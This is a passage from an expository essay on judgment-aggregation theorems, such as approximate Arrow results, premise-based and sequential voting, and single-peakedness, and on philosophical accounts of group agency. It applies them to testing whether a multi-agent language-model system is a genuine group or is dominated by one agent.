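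*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2010) proved that a rule for such questions must be close to an oligarchy if it is nearly always consistent and nearly satisfies independence, unless it almost always rejects one of the premises. The rate of inconsistency this theorem permits shrinks as the group grows. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) proved a result that does not depend on group size for rules that treat every claim the same way. If such a rule is nearly always consistent, it is close to an oligarchy or to a constant answer.

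The rate at which the group accepts claims helps to show how many oligarchs there are. If each member's opinions are decided by coin toss, a dictator accepts half of all claims, while an oligarchy of two accepts a quarter, because both must say yes. A nearly consistent rule that accepts half of all claims must therefore be close to a dictatorship. Computer scientists had proposed this as a test for dictators but could not prove that it worked. The theorem of Filmus and colleagues shows that it does.

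Alekseev and Filmus's *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025) later extended the approximate result to every agenda of yes-or-no questions. It proves that a rule which decides question by question and is almost always consistent is close to one that is always consistent. Whether the always-consistent rule is a dictatorship, an oligarchy or something milder depends on the agenda, as in the exact theorems.

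*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) applies this approach to groups that sort objects into categories. For example, five agents might assign six tasks to three teams, where every team must get at least one task. If the group decides task by task and almost always meets this requirement, then either one agent's choices determine nearly all the assignments, perhaps with the teams' names swapped, or some task nearly always goes to the same team.

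Filmus gives an example of the second possibility that satisfies unanimity and has no dictator. When all the members assign a task to the same team, the group does too. Otherwise it uses a default assignment that gives every team something to do. Five agents choosing at random among three teams would agree about a given task only 1 time in 81, so the default would nearly always apply. Engineers might well build a system like this, with a standard plan that only a unanimous group can change.

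### When the members already agree

The approximate theorems assume that members' views are independent, and most also assume that every view is equally likely. Nehama calls this combination "certainly unrealistic", and it is probably even less realistic for AI agents than for people. If all the agents have the same ranking, no number of consistent trials can show who decides.

Partial agreement among the agents weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose that on each trial, each of three agents reports a common ranking with probability 0.9 and a random ranking otherwise. Majority voting then cycles in only 0.16% of trials and has an 86% chance of producing no cycles in 100 trials. An observer who began with even odds between a coherent dictator and majority voting would, after seeing 100 trials without a cycle, assign the dictator a probability of 54%. If the agents' rankings were independent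 and random, the same record would raise that probability to 99.7%.

Voters can also become alike by influencing one another. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) studies a model in which every member feels a pull towards every other member's ranking. With no pull, a large group voting on three options cycles 8.8% of the time. As the pull strengthens, the rate falls, reaching zero at a critical strength. Up to that point, the approximate Arrow theorem still holds. Beyond it, the probability of a majority cycle is exponentially small in the number of members, so a large group can show no cycles without having a dictator. When each member feels a pull towards only one partner, the theorem holds however strong the pull is. Agents that all read the same discussion seem closer to the first model.

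There is good evidence that language models agree with each other more than independent voters would. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that agents' errors can be highly correlated because of shared training data, common prompts and interaction, so many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. Using different models doesn't necessarily make agents independent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' preferences become more alike as they become more capable. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, compared which kinds of question 20 models preferred to answer. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for occupational tasks.

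### Systems that do not decide question by question

Many multi-agent systems also do not satisfy independence, even roughly. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes systems that look for one solution to a task, for example by majority vote or consensus, and infers from Arrow's theorem that they have no optimal way of deciding. But a vote among complete answers picks a winner without comparing every pair of answers, and Arrow's theorem does not imply that such a vote must have a dictator.

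When one model combines the members' preferences, there may not be a stable rule to which a theorem could apply. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) had models choose on behalf of groups without telling them how to weigh the members' preferences. Given the same preferences, different models made different collective choices. GPT's choices matched one reference rule 95.5% of the time in the first preference setting and 55.6% in the second, while Claude's matched it 43.9% and 26.9% of the time.

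Small departures from independence would not matter much, since Nehama's theorem allows for them. The original supplier system departs from independence a great deal. With coin-toss opinions, its derived third answer overrides the majority on that question in 14.6% of profiles, the same profiles in which separate votes on all three questions would have produced a contradiction.

### How coherent single models are

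A single coherent model can make a whole group coherent, so the coherence of single models is the baseline for judging a group. An agent that chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin would, on average, have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three options was below 1%. A dictator whose choices cycle 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of showing no cycles in 100 trials, compared with 0.3% for three agents with random rankings who vote on each pair.

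Later work mostly supports the trend toward greater consistency in more capable models. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. For one set of questions, the probability of a preference cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favor whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. On the occupational tasks, the trend largely disappeared when the most biased models were excluded.

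Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking to some of the choices made by seven newer models and used it to predict 94.4% of the rest correctly. But the models did not reliably work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, which is a reason to doubt that a coherent ranking amounts to a goal.

Harder tests find less coherence:

- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models compared and found them less coherent than earlier work had claimed. Whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size.
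- *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and no model passed on all 12.
- *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical valuations in different ways, and none of them gave answers that fitted together.
- *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that cycles are common when models judge the quality of other texts or cases, especially when the judge is weak.

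In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that a single model can behave like a group. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, including a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across nearly all the tasks and models, cycles like this were too frequent or too large for one ranking with random errors to explain. A mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted the choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to nearly five, depending on the model. If a model with several rankings were a group's dictator, the group's choices would be incoherent, so an incoherent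 record does not rule out dictatorship either.

A group's rate of consistency is more informative when compared with its members' own rates. Suppose five agents share a ranking, but each independently gets 10% of pairs wrong. Each agent alone has a cycle in 9% of sets of three options, while a majority vote among them has one in 0.85%. If one agent were a dictator, the group's rate would also be 9%. A group that is much more coherent than any of its members is therefore some evidence against a dictator. However, an agent may make fewer mistakes after reading the other four agents' reasoning, so a group with a dictator could also be more coherent than any member working alone.

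### Measurements of groups

Few researchers, if any, have measured how often the choices of a group of language models form cycles. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework for collective agency could be applied to such groups, for instance to find out whether two models in a debate are colluding. The consistency index in *The Deliberative Deficit*, described earlier, measures a different property.

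Some studies find cycles in combined AI data, but their "voters" are not agents. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures such as accuracy and speed as voters that rank models, and found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a benchmark. The search covered many combinations of measures and models, so the figure shows that cycles exist but doesn't measure how common they are. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one model compared others on many instructions, and the combined verdicts were also non-transitive.

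The nearest experiment on groups of agents is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). Groups of 24 copies of one model interacted repeatedly until they settled on one of two words, and the experimenters compared each group's choice with the preference of a single copy that had no memory of earlier rounds. Groups sometimes reversed the individual preference. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" for two models and "his" for two others, although the four models' individual tendencies were nearly identical. The experiment does not measure transitivity, because preferences between only two options cannot form a cycle. It does show that a group of copies may not choose as one copy would, so a tester has to measure the group's coherence directly and record what each member preferred.

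## How a group can be consistent without a dictator

A group that is always coherent and has no dictator must violate at least one of the theorems' other conditions. Groups can do this in several ways, some of which need much less cooperation among members than others.

### Letting some answers settle others

The simplest way to give up independence is premise-based voting, in which members vote on each premise and the group derives the conclusion from the results, as in the voting version of the supplier system. In the contract case, one majority accepts that the contract was valid (P) and another that it was breached (Q), so a premise-based court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges reject liability. A court that voted only on the conclusion would clear the defendant and take no position on the premises.

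According to Grossi and Pigozzi's *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (2012), premise-based voting is generally the more reliable of the two if the members judge independently and each is more often right than wrong. But it can overrule a unanimous group. The three employees described earlier would approve the sacrifice that all three oppose, because each rejects a different premise. This can't happen with only two premises, because any two majorities share a member, who accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion. Grossi and Pigozzi also report Philippe Mongin's theorem that, on sufficiently rich agendas, only a dictatorship both satisfies independence for the premises and never overrules a unanimous group.

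Premise-based voting is a special case of a sequential procedure, in which the group takes the questions in a fixed order. Each majority decision stands unless it contradicts earlier decisions, in which case those decisions settle the question. For the three judges, the last question always loses its majority:

| Order of questions | P | Q | P and Q | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
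| P, Q, "P and Q" | yes | yes | yes | Judge 1 |
| P, "P and Q", Q | yes | no | no | Judge 2 |
| Q, "P and Q", P | no | yes | no | Judge 3 |

Whoever sets the order therefore chooses which judge's answers the court adopts. Someone who saw only one of these outcomes might mistake that judge for a dictator.

The order in which a group settles questions can also change what it believes about the facts. In an example that Grossi and Pigozzi take from Dietrich and List, three presidents consider whether a country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to act against it. One majority thinks the country has no such weapons, another wants to act, and a third holds that they should act if and only if the country has the weapons. If the presidents settle the weapons question first and the action last, they do not act. If they start with the action and end with the weapons question, they act and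 conclude that the country has the weapons.

The initial dispositions of an agent or group are the answers it would give if it considered each question separately. List proved in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* that the order of the questions matters exactly when these dispositions are inconsistent or leave out something they entail. The judges' majority views are inconsistent, so order matters to the court. Each judge's own views are complete and consistent, so if any one judge were dictator, the court would give the same answers in any order.

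Distance-based rules treat all the questions alike. They count the answers on which two sets of judgments differ, and choose the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the members' own sets. In the contract case, each judge's set has a total distance of 4 and rejecting all three claims has a total distance of 5, so the three judges' sets tie. Breaking the tie in favour of judge 1 would decide this case but would not make judge 1 a dictator, because the rule still chooses the other two judges' set whenever their answers are identical.

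When a group gives up independence, its members can gain by misreporting their views. Under premise-based voting, judge 3 can clear the defendant by falsely reporting a belief that there was no breach. Dietrich and List proved that a rule prevents such gains exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. For path-connected agendas, the only such rules that let every claim win under some profile are dictatorships.

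### Revising the group's record

A group can also remove a contradiction without a fixed procedure. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will run into the discursive dilemma and has to impose "the discipline of reason" on its collective views. On this account, the members keep track of what the group has already decided, notice when a new vote contradicts it, and decide together what to change.

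Suppose the supplier agents vote on one question a month. In January they decide that the supplier will miss its deadline, and in February they decide that the delay would do serious damage. In March they vote against switching suppliers. An agent that reads the record can point out the contradiction, and the group can then accept the switch or reopen either earlier vote. A sequential rule would have imposed the switch automatically.

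Pettit's slogan is that group agents are "made, not born". Majority voting does not by itself give a group coherent views, so the members have to reason about what the group thinks as well as about what they think themselves. Some of them will end up acting on a group view that they personally reject. (Philosophers dispute whether this makes the group an agent in its own right.)

In an AI system, this method needs a shared record and a step at which some agent checks it. If the designers let the orchestrator choose what to revise, it would settle every contradiction. But with five agents whose opinions on the premises were set by coin toss, contradictions would arise in only 14.6% of profiles. The votes would stand in the rest, so the orchestrator would have considerable power without being a dictator.

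### Members whose views line up

Majority voting can also be coherent if troublesome profiles never occur. Suppose three agents are choosing a small, medium or large budget, and each likes a budget less the further it lies from its favourite in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked. For example:

- A ranks them small, medium, large.
- B ranks them medium, large, small.
- C ranks them large, medium, small.

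Majorities prefer medium to small, medium to large and large to small, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of members, the median member's favourite beats every other option. Condorcet's profile is not single-peaked under any ordering of the options, because each option is somebody's last choice, and a member with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last.

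List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a similar condition for judgments, known as unidimensional alignment. It requires an arrangement of the members from left to right such that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The original supplier profile fails this test, but it passes if D and E change their minds as follows:

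| Agent | Will the supplier miss its deadline? | Would a missed deadline do serious damage? | Should the company switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The majority's answers are those of C, the agent in the middle, because neither side of an aligned group can form a majority without its middle member. With an odd number of members, the group's answers are therefore consistent whenever the middle member's are. List also proved that, on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only rule that treats all members and all claims alike and gives answers that are consistent and, except for ties, complete.

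C looks like a dictator here, but only because its view falls in the middle of the group. If new evidence persuades C that the supplier will deliver on time, C will answer no to all three questions. The group will still expect a missed deadline, by three votes to two, because D will then be in the middle. If C were a dictator, the group would change its answer too.

### Agents that share a base model

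Agents built on one base model may agree so often, whatever roles their instructions assign them, that the group is consistent even without a good rule for combining their judgments. The system is then as coherent as the model. It may have no dictator, but the agents have not formed an integrated group, because they had no disagreements to reconcile.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the agreement that comes from a shared model from the agreement that comes from discussion. They gave 25 agents different personas and initial stances, ran them all on the same model, and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In a matching solo run, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The variance in the solo agents' stances still fell by 44% on average. It fell further in the groups than in the solo runs in 98 of 108 comparisons, and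 in 53 group runs every agent that took a side ended on the same side. The shared model therefore explains a good part of the agreement without any interaction. Each run used one of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may keep to an assigned view better.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes a loss of variety in idea generation to the pattern of communication among the agents rather than to how faithfully they play their personas. In Fadel and colleagues' experiments, the network affected how often groups reached each kind of outcome but did not determine the outcome.

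Giving copies of a model different roles does not guarantee that they will reason differently. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, gave three copies of a model different role prompts and 100 school mathematics problems. The mean similarity of their written reasoning was 0.888, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same representation. Some similarity is expected because each problem has one right answer.

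Using several base models may not help much. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of specialised agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed papers. The agents' scores converged over successive rounds, and mixing models did not remove the resulting problems, because models from different families often had the same blind spots. In the hiring task, an agent instructed to be biased swayed the others, and they stayed biased after it was removed. So agreement can also come from one agent's past influence. To rule this out, a tester needs each agent's answers from before it interacted with the others.

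### Weaker standards of coherence

Arrow required both the group's preferences and its indifference to be transitive. This is demanding even for one person, who might ignore a price difference of one euro but not a hundred such differences added together.

*Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) gives an example of what dropping this standard allows. One member ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, a second ranks them y, x, z, and a third ranks them x, z, y. The group prefers one option to another only if all three members do, and is otherwise indifferent. It is therefore indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but prefers x to z. Its strict preferences never form a cycle, and all the members count equally.

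However, each member can also block any group preference. Gibbard proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, written in 1969–70) that something like this is unavoidable. Under Arrow's remaining conditions, there is always a fixed set of members who get their way when they agree and produce indifference when they do not. Duddy and Piggins quote Gibbard calling such an oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group". Most members have no say if the oligarchy is small, and it can seldom decide anything if it is large.

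Duddy and Piggins report John Weymark's theorem that a rule must still be an oligarchy if the group's ranking has to be transitive but can be incomplete, meaning that the group may have no view on some pairs of options. In this case, a disagreement among the oligarchs leaves two options unranked instead of tied.

A still weaker standard requires only that the group's strict preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose five agents rank one option above another only when at least four of them do. With four options, they can't produce a cycle. Each step would leave out at most one agent, so at least one agent would have to agree with all four steps and have cyclic preferences itself. With five options, a cycle is possible. Kenjiro Nakamura showed in the 1970s that such voting rules can always produce a cycle if there are enough options, unless some member has a veto.

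For judgments, the corresponding step is to let the group leave questions open. If it must still accept everything that follows from what it accepts, the rules that remain on the relevant agendas are again oligarchies. But if it only has to avoid contradictions, it can require a large majority to accept or deny any claim. On the supplier questions, any threshold above two thirds is high enough to prevent contradictions, so four votes out of five are enough. In the original profile, the group would then accept only that a missed deadline would do serious damage. In other profiles, it could accept both premises by four votes to one but take no position on switching, because only three agents accept both. A system that has to give the company an answer could not rely on this rule alone.

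### Using strengths of preference

Arrow's framework uses only the order in which each member ranks the options. The members of Condorcet's group could instead score them, and the group could add up the scores:

| Member | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 17 |

The group ranks z first, then y, then x. No cycle is possible, because each option has a single total. If member 1 raises y's score from 6 to 9, y moves to the top, although no member's ranking has changed. This violates Arrow's independence condition, but only because the group uses the size of members' scores as well as their order. Unlike in the points system described earlier, the group's choice between x and y does not depend on where anyone places z.

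This method makes sense only if the members' scores are comparable. Multiplying all of member 1's scores by ten would not change that member's own choices, but the totals would become 105, 70 and 17, and the group would adopt member 1's ranking whatever scores from 0 to 10 the other two gave. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds if members have numerical utilities that can't be compared between members. A common scale from 0 to 10 only partly solves this problem for AI agents, because an agent that uses the whole range has more effect than one that keeps to scores between 5 and 7.

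Probabilities share a common scale, so a group can average them. The average of several coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent, and, as List explains, equal averaging satisfies the counterparts of all the conditions that rule out non-dictatorial rules for yes-or-no judgments. If the three judges are certain of their views, their average probabilities are 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for "P and Q", which is coherent. But if the court turns each probability above one half into a yes, the original contradiction returns. Averaging also remains coherent with any other weights, even if one judge gets all the weight, so we can't tell from the coherence of a group's probabilities who supplied them.

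### Telling these groups from a dictatorship

Each of these ways of staying coherent suggests a different test:

| How the group stays coherent | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | an agent's reasons, but not its conclusion | the group's conclusion can change |
| Sequential voting | the order of linked questions | the answers can change |
| Revision of the record | the agents' access to the record | contradictions appear |
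| Agreement or aligned views | give the agents conflicting views | contradictions or cycles can appear |
| Vetoes or high thresholds | make one more agent dissent | a decision can give way to a tie or no answer |
| Adding up scores | an agent's scores, but not its ranking | the group's ranking can change |

If agent A is a consistent dictator with settled views of its own, none of these changes affects the result as long as A's ranking and judgments stay the same. In the original supplier profile, for example, a tester could persuade C that the supplier will deliver on time but that a missed deadline would do serious damage. C would still oppose the switch, so the votes on the conclusion would not change. Under premise-based voting, the system would stop recommending the switch, because only A and B would still expect a missed deadline. Under A's dictatorship, the system would still recommend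 the switch.

A real dictator may be less consistent than an ideal one. A language model with a position bias can change its answers when the order changes, and one that relies on the shared record may contradict itself when the record is removed. The tester should therefore run A alone under the same changes and count only the effects that do not appear in that run.

Finding no order effect means little unless the test profiles could have produced one. When opinions are set by coin toss, the order of the supplier questions affects the outcome of a five-agent sequential vote in only the same 14.6% of profiles. If twenty random profiles were each run once with the conclusion last and once with the deadline question last, there would be about a 4% chance that none showed an order effect. One pair of runs is enough with the original supplier profile, because the system recommends switching when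 the conclusion comes last and advises against it when the deadline question comes last.

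## Whether a group ruled by one member is still a group agent

The dictator confound weakens the evidence for group agency only if a dictatorship is not a group agent, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. They mostly discuss companies, courts and committees, and much of the debate concerns Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which holds that some groups are "agents in their own right".

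### Reading the group's views off its members

List and Pettit think a group contains nothing besides its members. Its views depend entirely on what the members think and how they organise themselves. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) argue that a rational group's judgment on a question generally has to depend on the members' whole sets of judgments across many questions, not only on their judgments on that question.

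The supplier system meets this standard when it votes on the premises. As described earlier, C can then reverse the system's advice by changing its own reasons while still opposing the switch, so knowing each agent's view on switching is not enough to predict the advice. Under A's dictatorship it is enough, because the system's answer to each question is A's.

The book reaches this standard by asking which condition of the impossibility theorem a group should give up. List and Pettit will not give up consistency or let the group leave many questions open, because an agent has to make up its mind. They also don't assume that the members' views will line up. Letting some members count for more than others would be undemocratic in many groups and would waste information the others hold. That leaves systematicity, the requirement to decide each claim separately and by the same standard, as the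 condition to give up. A dictatorship instead keeps systematicity and gives up equal weight for the members. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, points out that a dictatorship doesn't help someone who believes in group agents, because the group's attitudes then reduce to those of one person.

But a group can fail this test without having a dictator. If the group accepts a claim only when all five agents do, its view on each question depends only on the votes on that question. A group can also pass when one member has a great deal of power. In an earlier paper, List and Pettit mention a chair who decides what the group should think whenever its votes contradict each other. The group's answer to one question then depends on the votes on the others, as the test requires.

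The result also depends on when the tester records the agents' views, because an agent that decides for the others may read their reports first. Suppose A opposed the switch until it read B's evidence, and the system then adopted A's new view. A tester who records only the final views would conclude that A dictates and miss B's influence. To find out who shaped the decision, the tester needs the views the agents held before reading the reports.

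A dictatorship that fails the test may still be an agent. List's three conditions for agency, described earlier, require a system to represent the world, have goals and act on them. A system that does all this through A might qualify, though its mind would be A's. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, a reply to List and Pettit, also doubts that groups need to depend on their members' whole sets of judgments. It suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behaviour is probably enough to explain group agency.

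### If the whole behaves like one agent

On the behavioural view, a system is an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, so how the system came to be unified may seem not to matter. As Moen explains, the idea rests on a theory of mind in which the parts matter for their functions rather than their physical make-up. One person's action within a group could then play the role that a brain event plays in an individual. A defender of this view could accept that A decides everything and reply that A is the part of the group that decides.

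However, a description of A alone predicts the answers equally well. Similarly, Pettit (2023) says in *Five elements of group agency* that one could describe a group with a single ruler as an individual who has gained power by getting others to pursue that individual's desires. The choice of description also affects who could be responsible. List tentatively argues that companies and AI systems could qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions, but if the system is only A with helpers, the candidate for responsibility is A.

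Describing the whole system and describing A alone lead to different predictions once something happens to A. For Pettit, an agent must pursue its goals flexibly across different circumstances. For example, a robot built to set bottles upright has to cope with bottles of various shapes and sizes in various places. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child are acting together, but their organisation doesn't settle what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.

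For a group, the relevant circumstances include changes of membership. Pettit says that a group agent must be disposed to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". If A breaks down and the other four agents stop work or begin to pursue something else, then the goal that had predicted the system's behaviour well was A's. On the behavioural view, the source of the group's unity is therefore irrelevant only while the tester leaves the members in place.

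### Authority that the members grant

Thomas Hobbes thought that a crowd could become a single agent by appointing someone to speak for it. As Pettit describes the idea, the spokesperson sets the group's purposes, decides what it believes and gives the members their tasks. The spokesperson may direct everything personally or leave most of the work to routines and step in when something goes wrong. Either way, the members have agreed to be guided by what the spokesperson says the group thinks, so those statements settle what it thinks and can't be mistaken the way a report could be.

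On this view a dictatorship might be a group agent, since all the members help to make A's opinions the opinions of the group. Pettit calls this contribution acquiescence. Even someone who accepts a job to avoid starvation acquiesces in the employer's plans. But members must foresee that their work will contribute to what the group does. Pettit says ants and bees can form group agents without such foresight because they follow more or less mechanical routines.

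Pettit's account is about human beings, and it is unclear whether language models can acquiesce as human members do. A worker could perhaps acquiesce if it knows it is helping a team to review a supplier, but not if it receives an isolated request to summarise a contract. In that case, A would merely be using it as a tool. The instructions show what each worker was told about the group, but not whether following them is more like taking a job or more like a bee's routine.

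Pettit also wants most groups to do more than authorize a ruler. A dictator's voice and a majority's voice both exist before the group adopts them. Members who notice that their votes conflict, and decide together which one to give up, have to construct a voice. It must depart from the majority somewhere, and they choose where. Pettit concludes that a group that forms its views this way has a mind of its own. His claim does not extend to a group that adopts A's existing opinions.

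Commitments can help show whether A speaks for the group. A group that speaks through an authorized voice can't excuse a broken commitment by saying it was wrong about its own intentions. If the commitment was a pledge, it can't cite a change of mind either. Suppose A pledges on the system's behalf to give the supplier an answer by Friday, and an engineer replaces A on Thursday. If the rest of the system still treats the Friday deadline as binding, that is some evidence that the pledge was the group's.

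### Doubts about voting groups

Some critics doubt that even a well-organised voting group is an agent in its own right. If they are correct, a tester who rules out a dictator has still not found a group agent.

Moen objects that members vote strategically. Three members of a tenure committee agree that a candidate should get tenure only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks only the research is good, and C thinks only the teaching is. An honest vote on the premises would give the candidate tenure. But if B and C care most about the outcome, either can prevent this by voting no on both premises. If they care most about the reasons, the candidate gets tenure even when the committee votes on the conclusion, because B and C then misreport their views on the conclusion. Moen finds the same two results under a distance-based rule.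 The decision therefore depends on what the members care about and not on the committee's procedure.

Strategic voting can also give a group beliefs that make no sense if we treat them as the group's own. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policies, so they vote against every premise that would support one. The party then denies something that all its members believe. We can easily explain this denial by what the two members want, but not by the evidence available to the party.

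List and Pettit suggest two remedies for dishonest voting: choosing a procedure that suits what the members care about, or encouraging them to care about different things, including honesty. Moen replies that under the first remedy, the members' concerns still determine the decision. Encouraging honesty would work only if members knew each other's real views, wanted each other's approval and got it for voting sincerely, which is unlikely when most of them prefer the result of the dishonest vote. However, Moen accepts that if members did prefer to be honest, we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. The dispute is then about how members behave, and testers can check this for AI agents. They can ask each agent for its opinion privately, compare that with its vote, and see whether changing the procedure changes the decision.

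#### Whether groups have to be rational

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the aggregation results but argues that they do not show that group intentions are irreducible. We can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing anything about the person's neurons. A group can't speak for itself, so we have to work out its intention from its members' attitudes and the rule that combines them. Any group intention we can identify must therefore follow from such a rule. Since the rules we rely on do not always give rational outcomes, Flanagan concludes that groups are not wholly rational.

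Courts provide some support for this. Lawyers treat the majority's vote on the outcome as the court's decision even when the judges' published reasons, taken together, are contradictory. Flanagan does expect some rationality from groups, such as preferences without cycles, because it is hard to say what a group with cyclic preferences intends. Sugden (2012) had already raised the general question in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book. If group agents don't have to be fully rational, a coherence test can also reject real ones. A dictatorship would pass more easily, because a rational dictator's beliefs and intentions already fit together.

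Pettit's account of the spokesperson suggests a reply to Flanagan. If an authorized spokesperson's words determine what the group intends, a listener can learn its intention without knowing how anyone voted. But the listener still has to know that the members authorized the speaker. The same problem arises whenever an orchestrator writes "we recommend switching", which could express the group's view or only the orchestrator's.

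#### Whether individuals can explain the group

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, drew on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. They argue that the theorem's conditions do not generally describe how real groups decide. They also argue that the conditions, apart from consistency, do not generally describe how groups should decide.

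The board shows how a few members can dominate a group without formal power. A subgroup that favoured valuing assets at current market prices gained decisive influence, largely through forceful personalities. Native English speakers had an advantage in the discussions. Some members also influenced proposals before the board voted, by meeting the technical staff outside official channels or writing text for the staff to insert. A tester who looked only at votes would miss this influence.

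Alexander and Morley's main objection concerns systematicity. In the 1990s the board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards. If it failed, the international body of stock exchange regulators would not endorse any of its standards. It copied an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word and hardly discussed the details. The members' opinions of the standard's content don't explain why they approved it, so systematicity failed, but their worries about the deadline explain it well. Alexander and Morley conclude that a failure of systematicity does not show whether a group agent is reducible to its members.

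List and Pettit give a partial answer when they call the autonomy of group agents "epistemological rather than ontological", meaning that we have little chance of keeping track of a group agent by thinking about its members one at a time. Alexander and Morley reply that a group is not irreducible just because it is hard to explain. But that difficulty may matter more than irreducibility to someone auditing an AI system. If a description of the system's goals predicts its decisions better than weeks of reading each agent's logs would, the auditor has a good reason to use it.

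### When the role outlasts its occupant

Human institutions often keep their character when their leaders change. Suppose A has always made the supplier system's decisions, and the system recommends switching. The company gives A's role to a different model, F, which by itself would advise against switching. The role's instructions may change F's advice, so the tester should also run F alone with those instructions. The table shows three possible results.

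| F alone with the role's instructions | The system with F in the role | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| don't switch | don't switch | the system follows whichever model has the role |
| switch | switch | the role's instructions may be enough to explain the recommendation |
| don't switch | switch | the other agents or the shared record affect the recommendation |

In the first case, one dictatorship has replaced another. Whoever holds the role still decides, but the goals have changed.

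The second case is less clear. The system's goals survived a change of personnel, as Pettit requires, and they did not come from A's model alone. But the other four agents may still contribute nothing. If the instructions are to avoid a production stoppage at any cost, A and F could both obey them and ignore everyone else. The system's unity would then come from the director's role, which is only one part of the group. This may be a bigger problem with language models than with people, because a model may take most of its goals for a task from its instructions, while a new human director arrives with settled habits and aims.

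The third case is better evidence of group agency because something outside the role has changed the decision. That influence could still be a second agent ruling from behind the scenes, or a record full of A's old opinions, so the tester would have to change those as well.

### When the others can remove the ruler

A ruler's power may depend on the other members tolerating it. Pettit notes that a spokesperson binds the members only as long as they do not leave or revolt. Suppose A decides every yes-or-no question, but any three of the other four agents can replace it with an agent that shares their view. If they always did so when they disagreed with A, A would lose exactly when at least three of the five agents opposed it, so the system would be using majority voting.

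A would have much more power if all four had to agree to remove it. If each agent's opinion were set by a coin toss, A would get its way 94% of the time, compared with 69% under majority voting. Agents might also put up with decisions they dislike because replacing A is slow or difficult. In that case, only a serious disagreement could reveal the limits of A's power.

Those limits can affect decisions even if nobody ever removes A. Suppose A would like to recommend the switch but advises against it because the others would probably replace A for recommending it. A's stated decision will still prevail every time in the record. To find out whether the others matter, a tester could take away their power to remove A and see whether A's decisions change.

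It also matters who can remove A. If only the company's engineers can, A's position is just as conditional, but the other agents have no more say than before.

### What each view would need to observe

These positions require different evidence, and they do not agree about a pure dictatorship, in which A's views always become the group's.

| View | Is a pure dictatorship a group agent? | What would show that a system is one |
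|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | not in its own right | its answer to a question depends on the agents' views on other questions |
| Behavioural, with the members left in place | yes | its goals predict its choices |
| Behavioural, including changes of members | only if its goals survive A's departure | the same goals still predict its choices after any one agent is replaced |
| Authorization | possibly | the agents know they are acting for a group and follow its spokesperson when they disagree |
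| Constructed voice | no | the agents find contradictions in their joint views and decide together what to revise |
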